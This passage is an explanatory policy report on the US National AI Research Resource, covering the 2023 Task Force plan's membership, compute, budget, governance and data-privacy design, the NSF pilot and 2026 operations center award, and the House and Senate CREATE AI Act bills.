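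## What the Task Force produced and what Congress did next

In January 2023 the Task Force reported that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and asked Congress for about $2.6 billion over six years to build one. Congress has not yet passed a law establishing it. NSF has run a much smaller trial version since January 2024, and in September 2026 it chose two university computing centers to turn the trial into a lasting service.

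### Members and deadlines

The co-chairs had until 1 May 2021 to fill the twelve seats. The White House announced the members on 10 June, almost six weeks late. Lynne Parker of OSTP and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF led the group. The other federal members were Frederick Streitz of the Department of Energy and Elham Tabassi of NIST. The university members were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Julia Lane of New York University, Michael Norman of the University of California San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the University of Texas at Austin. The private seats went to Daniela Braga of the AI data company DefinedCrowd, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Andrew Moore of Google, and Mark Dean, who had retired from IBM and the University of Tennessee.

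Li had co-written Stanford's proposal, and Moore had served on the NSCAI. No Task Force member came from a civil rights group, a disability group, or a small college.

Section 5106 required an interim report within a year of the last member's appointment, and the Task Force published it on time, in May 2022. The final report was due six months later, in November. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) is dated 24 January 2023, so the Task Force finished about two months late. Under the bill's original schedule, the final report would have been due in March 2022.

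The Task Force used part of the extra time to consult experts and the public. By its interim report, it had held seven public meetings, heard from 39 experts and received 84 responses to its request for public comments (NAIRR Task Force, 2022). AI Now and Data & Society had sent theirs on 1 October 2021, only ten weeks before the interim report would have been due under the bill's original schedule. By the end, the Task Force had held eleven meetings and heard from 65 experts.

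### Who would use and run the resource

The NAIRR Task Force's final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), settles whether company scientists could use the resource, which the bill had left open. Academic researchers and students would come first, alongside nonprofits, government agencies and small businesses with federal research grants. Researchers at larger companies would get limited access for work in the public interest, and might be able to buy more.

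A majority of the members chose NSF as the agency responsible for the resource. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set its strategy, and an office of eight to ten federal employees would supervise an independent operator outside government. The operator would run the website, train users and review applications, but universities, laboratories and companies would run most of the computers.

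Applicants could get computing time through an agency's research grants or directly from the operator. The operator's staff would answer small requests, for about $1,000 worth of computing, within two weeks. Expert panels would judge larger requests every quarter.

The plan also has four advisory boards, including one on ethics. The operator would choose their members with advice from the government, and would not have to follow the boards' recommendations.

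### Computing and suppliers

The Task Force gave Congress an estimate of how much computing researchers needed, which the case for the bill had lacked. It measured computing in hours on a server with four graphics processors, the chips that most AI researchers use. The NAIRR would open with 48 to 60 million of these hours a year, enough for 50,000 researchers to use 1,000 hours each, or for 25,000 researchers and up to 40 teams working on problems as large as training GPT-3. By these figures, one such team would use about as much computing as 625 ordinary researchers. Capacity would later triple, and at least one machine would be able to train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

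The members wanted to both build and rent, combining publicly funded machines with discounted commercial cloud services. Every two years, agencies would hold a competition and pick at least six providers for six-year terms. About a third of the resource would therefore be new every two years, which deals with much of Etchemendy's worry about obsolete equipment.

No award could exceed $200 million, with $90 million for buying a system and $110 million for running it. The Task Force based this split on federal experience that running a computer costs up to 20 percent of its purchase price each year. At that rate, running Summit for five years would have cost up to $155 million, the same as its maximum purchase price. Buying and running it would have cost roughly $310 million before interest, well below the Stanford team's estimates for renting.

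Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reported that outside providers would own most of the resources. Companies could compete for awards, sell cloud time, or contribute tools and computing in exchange for access to the NAIRR. The cap on awards and the large number of providers would make it hard for one company to dominate. But the Task Force set no limit on the companies' combined share, and said that the balance would depend on who won the competitions. The plan does little to address the objection from AI Now and Data & Society, which concerned the power of the large technology companies as a group.

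### The budget

The Task Force proposed spending $2.25 billion on computing, data and other resources, $370 million on the operator, and $30 million on outside evaluation. The total is $2.65 billion, which the Task Force rounded down to $2.6 billion.

The Task Force based its estimate of computing costs on what one agency had spent between 2016 and 2021, plus enough to meet the requests that agency had been unable to satisfy. The result was about $53 million for every 1,000 users over the six years. At that rate, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 people, but the planned computing capacity was meant to serve up to 150,000. Cheaper hardware and light use by students might explain some of the gap, but the budget looks small for what the Task Force promised.

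### Data and privacy

The members largely followed the Stanford team's approach of controlling access to government data. They divided the resource into two zones, NAIRR-Open for public data and NAIRR-Secure for medical records and other legally protected data. In the secure zone, the operator would approve each project and person, monitor the work, and check results before anyone took them out. All users would take yearly training on privacy and civil rights.

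People who wanted confidential records from federal statistical agencies would still have to apply through the government's existing process, so they could not use the NAIRR to get around an agency's refusal. The Task Force expected the NAIRR to open with only public data, because the legal questions about sensitive data would take longer to settle.

Section 5106 had called for solutions to the barriers that kept government data from researchers, and these are the least developed part of the plan. The Task Force proposed a working group with the statistical agencies and closer cooperation with data.gov, a government website where it found scientific data sets "deeply buried", but the plan would not require any agency to release data.

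AI Now and Data & Society had also feared that companies would reuse models that academics had trained on public records. The operator would publish a register of projects and the data they used, so outsiders could see where a model came from. However, the Task Force wanted most products of federally funded work to be open source, with exceptions for protected data. This would make those products easier for companies to reuse.

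### The pilot

The Task Force's plan also included an optional pilot, much like the one the bill's sponsors had left out in 2020. NSF could pay for extra time on existing machines and invite researchers to apply, without waiting for the full system. President Biden ordered a pilot in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, and NSF launched it in January 2024 with partners that included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

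President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued. NSF already had the power to fund computing for researchers, so it probably didn't need the order. Four months before the pilot was due to end in January 2026, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals for a permanent operations center.

By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, including nonprofits, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) gives a total of about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. Even if every team had several members, this is a small fraction of the 50,000 researchers the Task Force wanted to serve at the start. NSF said the pilot had demonstrated demand for a national resource, but its totals count the projects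 that got help. The number of applicants it turned away would better measure unmet demand.

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead the operations center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Both belong to universities that had a member on the Task Force, and Stanzione runs the Texas center. The two centers will build a single website for the resource, coordinate its suppliers, train users and take over suitable parts of the pilot. They will also work with NSF's new State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are meant to expand access to computing through local partnerships.

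This is close to the operator's job in the Task Force's plan, but Bruch reports an award of $35 million over five years, about a ninth of the $310 million the Task Force had budgeted for the operator's first five years. The award pays for organization and services, not for the large computers that the plan would have funded separately. Ashley Atkins, one of the center's leaders, said it fits the Genesis Mission, the current White House's program to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which may help the center keep the administration's support.

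The center may also offer another way to handle sensitive data. In November, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) suggested using it to test how institutions could share computing power. The article also called for public funding of projects in which hospitals learn from one another's data but keep control of what they contribute. Such projects might revive some of the medical research that supporters promised in 2020, without a central store of patient records.

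### The CREATE AI Act

The Task Force attached draft legislation to its plan. Members of Congress introduced the first CREATE AI Act in 2023, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) introduced the current House version, H.R. 2385, on 26 March 2025. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, including Seth Moulton, who had also sponsored H.R. 7096.

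Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) introduced the Senate version, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026 with Mike Rounds, Cory Booker and Martin Heinrich, who had also sponsored S. 3890. The *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year of enactment.

Obernolte rewrote the House bill before the Science Committee voted on it. The new text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), is dated 22 June 2026. It would require NSF to establish the NAIRR only if the NSF director judged the pilot successful. It sets no criteria for success and no deadline for the decision, so a director who opposed the NAIRR could put off the decision indefinitely. It also identifies the pilot by citing Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier.

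| | Task Force plan, January 2023 | S. 4441, April 2026 | H.R. 2385 substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First services within 21 months of launch | Within a year of enactment | No date; depends on the pilot |
| Operator | Independent organization | NSF office, which may delegate tasks | NSF may choose an outside organization |
| Main aims | Innovation, diversity of talent, capacity, trustworthy AI | Research and workforce skills | Research, workforce skills and capacity |
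| Privacy and civil rights | Ethics board, data review and yearly training | No mention | NSF review and training for new users |
| Money | $2.65 billion over six years | No sum authorized | No sum authorized |

The section 5106 definition, which both bills reuse, mentions only "publicly available" data sets, so it fits poorly with the Task Force's plan for a secure zone. But both bills also list data in general among the resources, and NSF could argue that this lets it include restricted records.

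Under either bill, NSF could charge users and keep the fees to spend on the resource, but it would have to offer a free tier. The fees could matter because neither bill authorizes a specific sum. Congress could still provide money through NSF's yearly budget, and the House text would let other agencies contribute resources or funding.

The bills also differ on foreign ties. S. 4441 would exclude people who work for or represent certain foreign governments. Under the House text, an eligible institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Read literally, this could exclude every researcher at an American university with a campus there.

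The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. It had adopted Obernolte's text by voice vote, along with an amendment from Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) to make the NAIRR's resources work together. Obernolte argued that otherwise advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Supporters had made the same argument about access in 2020. At the same meeting, members discussed whether a federal AI standards center should get $20 million a year or $100 million.

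Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) have also included the NAIRR in a larger House draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call reported that the draft would also override many state AI laws. Joining a larger measure helped the Task Force bill, but a dispute over state laws could delay this one.

Rep. Zoe Lofgren of California, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take up the committee's AI bills before this Congress ends, according to her office. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills committees had approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The next day, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House had gone home until after the November elections. Neither H.R. 2385 nor S. 4441 appears to have had a floor vote by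 early December 2026. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.
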